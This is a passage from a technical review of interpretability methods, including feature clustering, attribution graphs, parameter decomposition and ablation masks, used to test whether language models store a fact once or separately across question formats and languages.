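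For controls, they shuffled the group labels in the first test and replaced the directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from the controls, which rules out a chance match but does not show that the match is close. With thousands of features, shuffled labels give almost the same score every time, so even a loose match would be many standard deviations away.

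Some of the match may also come from how an autoencoder works. Its encoder detects a feature by measuring how far the activations point in a certain direction. Liu and Deng (2026) report in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that in autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, this direction is closely aligned with the one the decoder uses. Features with similar directions therefore respond to similar activations, and we would expect them to fire together more often. The control with random directions removes both this effect and any organisation in the model, so it can't separate the two.

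Neither control holds the topic constant. Code differs from prose in subject, vocabulary and format, and any of these could produce the lobe. The method also puts every feature in exactly one group. A feature that fires in 30 per cent of code windows and 20 per cent of prose windows might be placed in the code lobe, although the model uses it in both. The lobes therefore cannot show whether the model stores a fact about Python once or separately for code and prose.

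Later work suggests that such clusters largely follow the subjects of the text. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) linked features that fired in the same sentences of a textbook, and the resulting graph matched the book's chapters and, within the part on respiration, its subchapters. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect something similar. They show that, under certain assumptions, training a sparse autoencoder amounts to fitting a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of themes. Each feature then corresponds to a theme. Their argument applies to vectors that summarise whole documents, so it supports this reading of token-level features only by analogy.

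### How the window and the dictionary change the clusters

Whether two features count as active together depends on the length of the text window. In "The capital of France is Paris", a feature for France might fire only on "France" and a feature for Paris only on "Paris", so they would co-occur in the sentence but not on any single token. In a 256-token window from a travel article, they might also co-occur with features for wine, railways and museums. Longer windows therefore tend to group features by topic, while single tokens group features that describe the same word or phrase.

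Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often features were active on the same token in *GPT-2 Small* and *Gemma-2-2b*. They measured affinity with the Jaccard score and removed weak connections until the largest remaining cluster had at most 200 features. This left most features unconnected to any other. One cluster contained features for "one of", "some of" and "all of". Mixtures of the last two corresponded to phrases from "many of" to "almost all of", depending on which was stronger. These features seem to describe different points on a single scale, so the cluster is more like one feature split into pieces than a collection of facts.

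Clarke and colleagues' conclusion that most features are independent depends on their cutoff for connections between features. Before they applied it, many pairs fired together much less often than independent features would, and some more often. Spectral clustering has the opposite bias, because it puts every feature in a group and returns as many groups as the investigator requests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used a method that does not require the number of groups to be set in advance. It kept the 1 per cent of feature pairs whose firing was most informative about each other, divided the resulting graph into communities, and found 814 clusters of at least four features. The counts of two lobes and 814 clusters depend on the method as well as the model.

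Clarke and colleagues compared seven autoencoders for the same layer of *GPT-2 Small*, with dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features, and found that clusters became smaller and less common as the dictionary grew. One likely reason is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones.

In the example of the 100 documents, suppose a larger dictionary splits the feature for cities into one for capitals and one for other cities. Each new feature fires in 10 documents, the feature for France also fires in 9 of those 10, and the two new features never fire in the same document. The phi between the France feature and either new feature is 0.58, compared with 0.875 for the original cities feature, and the phi between the two new features is −0.11. This could change the clusters even though the language model is unchanged.

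Sometimes a general feature exists alongside the specific ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention an example from earlier work in which a feature for words beginning with L may fail to fire on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word. Two closely related features then appear not to fire together, but in other cases they can. In a comment on *Broken Latents*, a post about how autoencoders handle co-occurring features, Clarke describes a cluster with separate features for the days of the week and a more general one for whether a space comes before the word.

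Splitting can also make a single store of knowledge look compartmentalised. A large dictionary might have one feature for "Paris" in lists of options and another for "Paris" in prose. The two would rarely be active together, and each would cluster with other features of its format. But the model might have retrieved "Paris" with the same weights in both cases, and the autoencoder might have learned two features because the surrounding text differed.

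### Features that change from one training run to the next

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce substantially different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose trained such pairs and matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. In *Pythia-160M*, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42 per cent of them. In *Llama 3 8B*, a larger model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. Across nine training runs on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

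Larger dictionaries had less overlap between runs, so choosing a big dictionary to get more specific features also makes them less repeatable. Many of the features that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret, so a cluster with a convincing description might disappear in the next run.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 to examine what changes between runs. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. They found that 52 per cent of the features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

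The unstable features of different runs occupied much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differed. In the two-unit network described earlier, for example, one run might describe the activity with p and q and another with their sum and difference, both accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing.

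This suggests comparing the subspaces that clusters span in different runs, instead of looking for the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspace of all the unstable features together, so their result does not show that smaller clusters, such as lobes, would reappear.

Investigators could also leave out the unstable features, since removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. But the unstable features also fired less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent. Many responded to word fragments or punctuation, though a feature for an obscure fact would also fire rarely, and an investigator might discard it with the rest.

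Some hierarchical dictionaries are more repeatable. One type, HierarchicalTopK, learns to reconstruct the activations at several levels of detail, using a few features for a rough version and more for a finer one. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 72 per cent of its features were stable and 3 per cent unstable. It captured 87.6 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89.2 per cent for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Its levels are levels of accuracy, so it does not necessarily place a feature for Paris under one for France. The comparison did not test whether the clusters became more stable.

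Repeatability is also a better test of autoencoders than how meaningful their features seem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, few features were stable, yet automatic methods could still produce descriptions that predicted well when the features would fire. Clusters could be tested in a similar way by running the whole procedure on an untrained model. If lobes for code and prose appeared there too, they would reflect differences in the text rather than anything the model had learned.

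### From firing together to being stored together

Even a cluster that persists within a single topic describes activations, while knowledge is stored in weights. Li and colleagues' features come from the residual stream, where a feature for Paris would look the same whether one set of weights produced it in every context or different sets produced it for quizzes and prose. Conversely, the same weights could store the capitals of France and Burkina Faso, but the features for the two would rarely fire together because few texts mention both countries.

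Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, asked *Gemma-2-2b* for the capital, currency and language of ten countries. They removed features that fire on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. Then, within each prompt, they connected features in neighbouring layers whose activation strengths rose and fell together from token to token. This produced separate groups of features for countries, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital of".

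Switching off the group for China and strengthening the one for Nigeria made the model answer as if the question were about Nigeria. Such substitutions worked in 96 per cent of cases for countries, 93 per cent for relations and 90 per cent for both together. Using only the most influential feature from each group reduced these figures to 83, 83 and 75 per cent. Removing the groups for one country and relation left the model's answers about other combinations almost entirely correct. The researchers chose the groups partly by hand, looking for ones whose removal had the expected effect, so an automatic procedure might have lower success rates.

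The model combines the group for China with the group for capitals, and no single group corresponds to the fact that Beijing is the capital of China. The weights that turn the combination into "Beijing" could be anywhere downstream. The researchers found the groups using incomplete sentences, but the groups also worked on direct questions. This is good evidence that the two formats share a representation of the country and the relation. The model could still use separate weights to look up the answer in each format, because both sets of weights could take the same features as input.

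The function of even a single feature is uncertain without an intervention. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that changing the strength of a feature that corresponded to at most one concept generally affected many concepts. One response is to trace causal links and group parts of the network by what they contribute to the output. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) takes this approach, grouping features that repeatedly play the same role in circuits.

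In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated each neuron's influence on the predicted token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the token's log probability. They connected neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This correction does not remove the effect of topic, since two neurons that are independent within a topic can still be influential together more often than predicted across all prompts. The researchers therefore tested the resulting groups on new prompts, first by removing a group, then by keeping it and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

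One group of 42 neurons supported multiplication and division in explicit sums, in prime factorisation and in converting kilometres to miles. If the group held a fact, its role in several contexts would be evidence for unified storage. But the groups that Shilov and colleagues describe mostly handle grammar, formatting, common phrases, copying and arithmetic. For about 90 per cent of the new prompts, no group of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of even a single layer, so this method may be unable to find many facts.

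*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. A co-occurrence cluster is therefore most useful as a hypothesis about where to look. To test a supposed cluster of quiz knowledge, an investigator could first calculate phi separately for each topic and format, using new facts and several autoencoders. If the features still cluster, the investigator could then find the weights that produce them when the model answers "Paris" in a quiz, and check whether disabling those weights also prevents the model from completing "The capital of France is".

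## Comparing circuits and parameter components across contexts

To study how a network computes a feature such as the one for Paris, researchers can use an attribution graph to trace what activated it, or use parameter decomposition to split the weights into pieces and see which pieces are necessary in each context.

### Building an attribution graph

To build an attribution graph, researchers first replace the model's MLPs with transcoders. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Without these cross-layer contributions, a signal that persists through ten layers could appear as ten separate features.

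A researcher runs a single prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and records which features are active at each token. The researcher then freezes the attention patterns and the other parts of the computation that depend non-linearly on the input, so that each active feature affects later features in proportion to its strength. If a feature for France has a strength of 3, and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the input of a feature that promotes "Paris", the connection between them has a weight of 1.5.

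A feature's total influence on the answer is the sum of its influence along every path between them. Suppose 60 per cent of the input to the answer "Paris" comes from the feature that promotes it, and 10 per cent comes directly from the France feature. If the France feature also supplies half the input to the promoting feature, its total influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. Researchers then prune the graph. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) kept the features that together accounted for 80 per cent of the effect on the output.

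In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) report that even a short factual prompt typically gives an attribution graph of 600 to 5,000 features in *Gemma-2-2b*. They sort these features by how they respond to several related prompts. In the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was active on "is" and seemed to detect that word. But on other prompts it peaked on whichever small word came just before "capital", so it probably helps the model say "capital".

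To test their groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one US state and strengthened those for another. The model switched to the second state's capital in 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features and 4.2 per cent for features chosen only for their influence. On questions about the first names of painters, only 18.9 per cent of swaps succeeded. Sorting features this way can help in comparing contexts because it separates those that detect words in the prompt from those that promote the answer.

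An attribution graph omits some of the computation. Its error nodes represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and much of the influence on an answer can pass through them. If two contexts share weights whose effects end up in the error nodes, their graphs will not show that the weights are shared.

Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to one place rather than another. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph may show attention carrying information from the option "Paris" but not why attention selected "Paris" over "Lyon". An access route that works by directing attention to the right place would therefore be largely missing from the graph.

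### Measuring the overlap between two graphs

Suppose an investigator builds one graph for "The capital of France is" and another for a multiple-choice question about the same fact. The prompts have different lengths, so matching features token by token makes little sense. It is simpler to list every feature that appears anywhere in each graph and calculate the Jaccard overlap of the two lists, the shared features as a fraction of all the features. If the graphs have 290 and 500 features and share 40, the overlap is

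40 / (290 + 500 − 40) = 40 / 750 = 0.053.

The highest possible score for graphs of such different sizes is 290 / 500 = 0.58, which would require the larger graph to contain all of the smaller, so this score is not as low as it looks. Whether 40 shared features is more than chance would produce depends on the size of the pool they come from. Two random draws of 290 and 500 features from a pool of 20,000 would share about 290 × 500 / 20,000 = 7 features, give or take about 3. If only 3,000 features ever appeared in graphs for such prompts, random draws would share about 48, which is more than 40.

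Because the size of the pool is a guess, real graphs make better controls. Graphs for two wordings of the same fact in the same format show how much overlap to expect when little has changed. Graphs for different facts in different formats, such as a sentence about France and a quiz question about Japan, show how much overlap comes from words like "capital" and from general grammar. If the two graphs for France overlap by 0.15, an overlap of 0.05 between France and Japan would suggest that the formats share something specific to the fact, while an overlap of 0.14 would suggest that they share almost nothing specific to it.

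The plain Jaccard overlap also counts a feature with a tiny influence as much as one that nearly determines the answer. A weighted version compares each feature's influence in the two graphs, using zero if the feature is absent, and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If a France feature has influences of 0.4 and 0.3 in the two graphs, and each graph also has one feature the other lacks, with influences of 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, the weighted overlap is 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.43. The unweighted overlap is 1/3 = 0.33.

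Palit and colleagues found overlaps about as low as 0.053 when they compared graphs for truthfulness and reasoning in *Gemma-2-2b*. They traced each graph back from a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations) instead of from the next token. Their truthfulness probe distinguished true statements, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", from false ones, such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka". Their reasoning probe distinguished questions that need several facts from those that need one.

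The average overlap between the truthfulness and reasoning graphs stayed below 0.07 across all pairs of layers. The two sets of graphs shared fewer than about 40 features. By the final layers, about 250 features appeared only in the truthfulness graphs and 460 only in the reasoning graphs. The overlap was close to zero when one graph came from an early layer and the other from a late one, so investigators should compare graphs traced from similar depths.

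These graphs concern two different properties, so their low overlap is not evidence that the model stores a fact separately for each context. Graphs for a single property also varied widely between prompts, but the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature would. Two individual graphs might therefore differ only in their less important parts, so a comparison of contexts should use many prompts in each and look for features that recur.

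The overlap also depends on which output the investigator traces. For the same true and false statements, Palit and colleagues built one graph from the truthfulness probe and another from the next token. About 190 features appeared in both graphs, 168 only in the probe graph, and 297 only in the token graph, an overlap of about 0.29. This complicates comparisons between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, because a graph traced from the letter "B" partly explains how the model chose a letter, while one traced from "Paris" explains how it chose a city. Asking the model to write out its chosen answer in both formats would remove this difference.

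### Features that languages share

Comparing translations comes closer to comparing one fact in two contexts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three prompts shared features for smallness and for opposites, and also had features specific to the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with synonym features found using an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.

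The researchers also measured how much languages share features across paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each layer, they calculated the Jaccard overlap between the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while the middle layers shared many more. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the shared proportion was more than twice as high as in the smaller model.

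This is evidence for partly unified storage. It also suggests that larger models may share more, a pattern that did not appear in the small models of Blum and colleagues. But the comparison involved only two models, which may have differed in more than size. The overlap also covers everything in a paragraph, including its topic and style, so it does not measure how many facts the languages share.

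The results are also compatible with separate storage for each language. Two languages, like the two formats that Deng and colleagues tested, can share features and still use different weights to look up the answer. If both sets of weights activated the same Paris feature, the lists of features would be identical, but correcting one set would leave the other unchanged. Feature splitting can instead make the graphs differ more than the storage does.

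### Changing a fact to see what moves

One way to connect features to stored facts is to change the weights and rebuild the graph. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in *Gemma-2-2b* using MEMIT, which makes small changes to the MLP weights in several layers. Their main example changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They built a graph for the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same transcoder for both so that each feature kept its identity.

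For each feature at each token, they calculated

change = (strength after − strength before) / (larger of the two).

A feature that falls from 4 to 1 scores −0.75. One that disappears scores −1, and one that appears for the first time scores 1.

Most of the movement was uninformative. Across 500 edits, 94 per cent of the nodes in a typical edited graph counted as new, and 27 per cent of those in a typical original graph disappeared. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features moved on control prompts that the edit should not affect, such as prompts about other landmarks in Paris. When they kept only the nodes that moved farther than 99 per cent of those in the control prompts, the share of new nodes fell to 14.0 per cent and the share that disappeared fell to 3.2 per cent.

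In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that disappeared included one that responds to phrases like "Louvre Museum in Paris" and one for the French Revolution. Those that appeared included features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy. The edit therefore affected a network of associations as well as the name of the city. But some features with no clear meaning also appeared in a dozen unrelated edits, so they may be traces of the editing method.

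To check that the new features mattered, Friedman and Song activated them in the unedited model for 24 edits. The top 5 per cent raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of the most influential features in the graph. Their method had no clear advantage at suppressing the old answer, as the two selections lowered its score by 42.4 and 41.3. Choosing influential features worked better than their stricter selection, which was based on the control prompts.

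This is weak support for using the method to locate where the model originally stored the fact, because that depends on the old answer. Many of the new features appeared at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7 to 10, but MEMIT edited layers 3 to 10, so their position may reflect where MEMIT made its changes more than where the model had stored the fact.

The edit also made the transcoder less accurate. Friedman and Song measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through features rather than error nodes. The score fell by about 0.3 on the edited prompts and ended at 0.49 in the Eiffel Tower example, so about half the influence bypassed the features. It also fell on rewordings of the edited fact but hardly changed on the control prompts. This suggests the edit reached other wordings, although a rewording is a smaller change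 than a new task or language.

Comparing how an edit changes the graphs in two contexts would be more informative than comparing whole graphs. If a single edit removed Paris features from the graphs for both sentence completion and multiple choice, the changed weights would affect both formats. Friedman and Song released a tool that pools changes over several wordings of a fact, but did not evaluate it.

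### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights directly. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. A rank-one matrix does something very simple. It measures how far its input points in one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ.

There are many ways to split a matrix like this, and they can give different impressions of how a network divides its work. Consider a matrix that multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 2, and suppose quizzes use only the first input and prose only the second. One way to split it is

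[3 0; 0 2] = [3 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 2],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Quizzes then need only the first subcomponent and prose only the second. But the same matrix is also the sum

[1.5 1.5; 1 1] + [1.5 −1.5; −1 1],

and with this split both contexts need both subcomponents. The division between contexts is invisible, although the network is the same. Parameter decomposition therefore searches for a split in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.

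*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses ablation to define how much a model needs each subcomponent on a given input. This causal importance ranges from 0, where any reduction in the subcomponent's strength should leave the output unchanged, to 1, where the model needs it at full strength. A separate small network predicts these values. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 0.2 keeps between 20 and 100 per cent of its strength. Training rewards a decomposition that preserves the output under these reductions while keeping the importance values low.

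The researchers tested this method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Random reductions can miss harmful combinations, so a later version, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), added adversarial ablation, which searches for the reductions that damage the output most. The search can reduce only subcomponents that the method has marked as less than fully important.

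Testing many combinations of removals helps find important subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score for Paris by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss them. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so a test that also tries other combinations counts both as important.

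The other error would be to find compartments that don't exist. A decomposition could invent a separate component for every training prompt and mark only that component as important on that prompt. Each component would reproduce the right output for its own prompt, so the network would look completely compartmentalised even if it had a single store. But the test also switches on some of the other invented components, which would spoil the output.

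Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, tiny compared with current models. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 were used, and the model needed about 205 of them at a typical token. When they varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number used, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever their dictionaries grew. The decomposition is therefore less likely than transcoders to split one store of knowledge into several just because more subcomponents are available.

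Parameter decomposition also includes attention, which attribution graphs usually hold fixed. Many subcomponents spanned several attention heads. For instance, one pair directed attention to recent tokens in more than one head. Decomposition might therefore reveal a route to stored knowledge that an investigator would miss by studying heads one at a time.

The decomposition is only an approximation. Randomly reducing the subcomponents marked as unimportant raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level the original model had reached after 27 per cent of its training. When an adversarial search chose the reductions, the divergence between the original and altered outputs rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of the search to 40.2 after 320. Some of these subcomponents therefore still affect the output in certain combinations, and two contexts could share more than their lists of important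 subcomponents show.

### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a stored fact probably involves several matrices, so the subcomponents that store it have to be grouped. The obvious way is to group subcomponents that tend to be important on the same inputs. The researchers could do this by inspection for the toy networks. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a procedure based on minimum description length, the principle that the best grouping gives the shortest description of the data. The procedure merges groups step by step, and the result depends on a setting called alpha.

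As a simplified example, suppose that naming one of 1,024 groups takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and that each subcomponent in a named group takes another 2 bits. Two subcomponents are each important on 100 tokens. Describing them separately takes 200 × (10 + 2) = 2,400 bits. If they are important on the same 100 tokens, merging them reduces the total to 100 × (10 + 4) = 1,400 bits. If they are never important together, merging them raises it to 200 × (10 + 4) = 2,800 bits, because every description now includes a subcomponent that is not important on that token.

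In this example, merging the two saves bits if they are important together on at least 29 tokens. If each subcomponent required 20 bits instead of 2, they would have to be important together on more than 80. The number and size of the groups therefore depend partly on the investigator's choice, as in feature clustering.

If a network stored separate copies of a fact for quizzes and for prose, the copies would rarely be important at the same time, so a procedure like this would tend to keep them apart. But it could also merge subcomponents because they share a topic, so its groups need the same controls as clusters of features do.

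Bushnaq and colleagues found that most subcomponents were interpretable on their own, and they rarely used clustering. Their results are therefore evidence that individual subcomponents can be meaningful, but not much evidence about whether larger groups of them correspond to facts or contexts.

### Comparing subcomponents between prompts

Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs from subcomponents. They looked for the subcomponents that the model needed to predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown" and "his" in "The prince lost his crown". The two graphs had 150 and 160 subcomponents, respectively, and shared 95 at the same positions, a Jaccard overlap of 95 / 215 = 0.44. The shared subcomponents included a pathway that responds to "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The subcomponents that carry the information that a princess is female appeared only in the princess graph.

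This comparison keeps the form of the sentence and changes its content, the opposite of asking for the same fact in two contexts. It is a useful control because it shows how much overlap the form alone can produce. Two prompts about the capital of France could also overlap substantially because both require the model to find a noun and predict a city.

The pruning method can matter even more. When Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the princess graph without adversarial ablation, only six subcomponents remained. Using these alone, the model assigned "her" a probability of 0.895, up from 0.586 originally. But adversarial ablation of the other subcomponents reduced the probability to less than 0.0005. The six could produce the answer, but they did not fully explain how the model normally reached it. Two small graphs pruned this way might have no subcomponents in common even if the complete computations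 shared many.

Two contexts that share a subcomponent come closer to sharing stored knowledge than two that share a feature, because a subcomponent is made of weights. But the subcomponent may still have a different role in each context. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs in some decompositions that one subcomponent served two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative. Other subcomponents are so general that the model uses them on nearly every prompt. The pair that attends to recent tokens was important on more than 96 per cent of tokens.

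The most relevant subcomponents would be those that the model needs for France and Paris in both contexts but not for Japan and Tokyo in either. Finding none would favour compartmentalised storage, provided the decomposition was accurate for both contexts. If there were some, the contexts would share at least part of what is specific to the fact, but that part might be a representation of France rather than the weights that link it to Paris.

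Bushnaq and colleagues do not make this comparison, and their model is probably too small to answer multiple-choice questions reliably. Comparing across different sentence wordings would be a more realistic first test. For larger models, researchers can train a mask that isolates the parameters needed to recall one fact in one task, without decomposing the whole network.

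## Removing and restoring a candidate cluster to see what depends on it

A mask is a list of some of a network's neurons and attention heads. Suppose a mask lists the parts thought to store the capital of France for multiple-choice questions. An investigator then has to check that the model can't answer correctly without these parts (necessity), that they carry enough information to supply the answer (sufficiency), and that they do so only for this fact in this format (specificity).

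Ablation tests necessity. If removing the marked parts lowers accuracy from 90 to 18 per cent, the relative drop is 80 per cent.

Activation patching tests sufficiency. The investigator compares accuracy on the intact question (clean), with a placeholder instead of "France" (corrupted), and with the placeholder but the marked parts' saved activations inserted (patched). The share of the loss that patching restores is

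reconstruction rate = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If accuracy is 90 per cent in the clean run, 10 per cent in the corrupted run and 74 per cent in the patched run, patching recovers 64 of the 80 percentage points lost, a rate of 80 per cent.

To test whether the cluster is specific, the investigator repeats the removal and patching on other questions, such as a multiple-choice question about Japan and an open question about France. If it is specific, removing it should not change those answers, and patching it should not restore them when a placeholder hides the country.

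Each criterion is easy to meet alone, because a mask that marks the whole network meets the first two and an empty mask meets the last.

Researchers define these terms differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency by keeping a circuit and replacing the activations everywhere else. This test is stricter than patching, after which the rest of the network can still help. *MechRL* (2026) calls a circuit specific if a random circuit of the same size fails to reproduce the behaviour.

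### Training a mask for one fact in one format

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained masks to find the weights that small groups of related facts depend on in GPT-2 models. They measured the effect of removing weights by the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. One set of masks removed about 1.4 per cent of the weights under consideration, which raised perplexity by 591 on the chosen facts and lowered it by 0.2 on other facts. Random masks of the same size raised it by 24 on the chosen facts and 15 on the others.

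Elhelo and colleagues adapted this method to a single fact in a single format. They used the five relations from their behavioural test but dropped sentence completion, which does not suit models trained for conversation. They added two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. They kept only facts on which the model did well in every format, so their results describe well-known facts.

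The search gives every neuron and every head an adjustable number. A function maps this number to a value between 0 and 1, and the mask removes the component if the value is below 0.5. This cutoff has no useful gradient, so training computes the gradient as if the mask used the value directly. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The loss that the search minimises has four terms:

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × sparsity.

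The necessity term is the squared difference between the probability of the correct answer after removal and the probability of guessing it, which is 0 for free-form answers, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for two. When the question offers options, an extra term favors masks whose removal moves the lost probability to the wrong options, so that the model changes its answer instead of losing the ability to answer. The sufficiency term is the squared difference between the correct answer's probability in the patched run and its probability on the intact question. The specificity term is the sum of the squared changes that both interventions cause for other facts in the same format and for the same fact in other formats. The sparsity term is the share of neurons plus the share of heads that the mask marks.

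Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.95 in multiple choice. If removal lowers this to 0.35, the necessity term is (0.35 − 0.25)² = 0.01, leaving aside the extra term for wrong options. If patching restores it to 0.80, the sufficiency term is (0.80 − 0.95)² = 0.0225. If removal also lowers the probability on an open question from 0.90 to 0.80, this adds 0.01 for specificity. A mask that marks 1 per cent of the neurons and no heads adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for sparsity, more than the other three terms combined. This strongly pushes the search towards masks with fewer neurons.

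Elhelo and colleagues had ten wordings for each format. They discarded the three on which the model did worst, trained the masks on five and tested them on the other two. They also kept a quarter of the other facts for testing. For each fact, they trained the masks for different formats one after another in random order, and no mask could use a component that an earlier mask had used, so the masks for each fact were disjoint. The masks for the three main models took about 2,200 GPU hours.

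### What the masks removed and restored

The table gives the ranges across formats for official languages in *OLMo-2-7B* and for capitals and official languages in *Gemma-2-27B*, the largest model in the experiment.

| Effect of the mask | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative drop in accuracy on its own fact and format after removal | 29 to 89% | 10 to 93% |
| Change on other facts or formats after removal | at most 8% | at most 2% |
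| Reconstruction rate on its own fact and format | 69 to 102% | 49 to 100% |

A rate above 100 per cent means that the model did slightly better with patching than on the intact question. In the larger model, patching restored little on other questions, except that the parts for filling in a blank also restored 45 per cent of the loss on open questions about official languages. These two formats therefore seem to share a good deal, even where their masks share little.

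The low end of the range for removal comes mostly from one format, where the model has to pick the incorrect one of two options. This is partly because a model that always answered correctly before removal and now guesses is still right half the time, so its accuracy falls by only 50 per cent.

To compare formats, Elhelo and colleagues corrected the accuracies for guessing and combined the results into an entanglement score:

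entanglement = [(1 − target drop) + change on other facts + change in other formats] / 3.

Each quantity is a fraction of the original accuracy. If removing the mask for Paris in open questions lowers target accuracy by 0.80, changes accuracy on other facts in that format by 0.03 and changes accuracy on the same fact in other formats by 0.07, the score is (0.20 + 0.03 + 0.07) / 3 = 0.10. A perfectly separable fact would score 0.

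Formats in which the model recognises the answer averaged 0.21, compared with 0.11 for formats in which it produces the answer. But four-option multiple choice scored only 0.15, close to the 0.12 for open questions and 0.13 for filling in blanks. Most of the difference came from true-or-false statements, at 0.25, and picking the incorrect option, at 0.24.

A high score can result from a small target drop, even if removing the mask barely affected performance on other questions. A mask that had no effect would score 1/3 because its target drop would be zero. A target drop of 0.45 with changes of 0.04 elsewhere gives (0.55 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.21, which is the average score for recognition formats. The search may have stopped short because removing more would have harmed performance on other questions, which would be real entanglement, or because it failed to find the right parts.

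### What happens when the model reasons first

Reasoning could help a model that has separate parameters for each format, because the model could restate the question in another format. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by removing the parts they had found with masks and letting the model write up to 200 tokens of reasoning before it answered.

When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own parts lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent if the model answered directly and by 12 to 30 per cent if it used reasoning. Reasoning could therefore help the model recover much of what it had lost.

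They then removed the parts for a different format, choosing for each fact the format whose removal did the most damage. This lowered accuracy by at most 8 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 11 to 31 per cent when it used reasoning. Reasoning made the model depend less on the parts for the question's own format and more on the parts for other formats.

Choosing the most damaging format probably exaggerates the second result. If accuracy with reasoning varies more from one removal to the next, the worst of several removals will look worse, even if the average effect is no larger. A long answer also gives the removal more chances to disturb a step unrelated to the fact. A fairer comparison would use the average over all other formats, together with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons.

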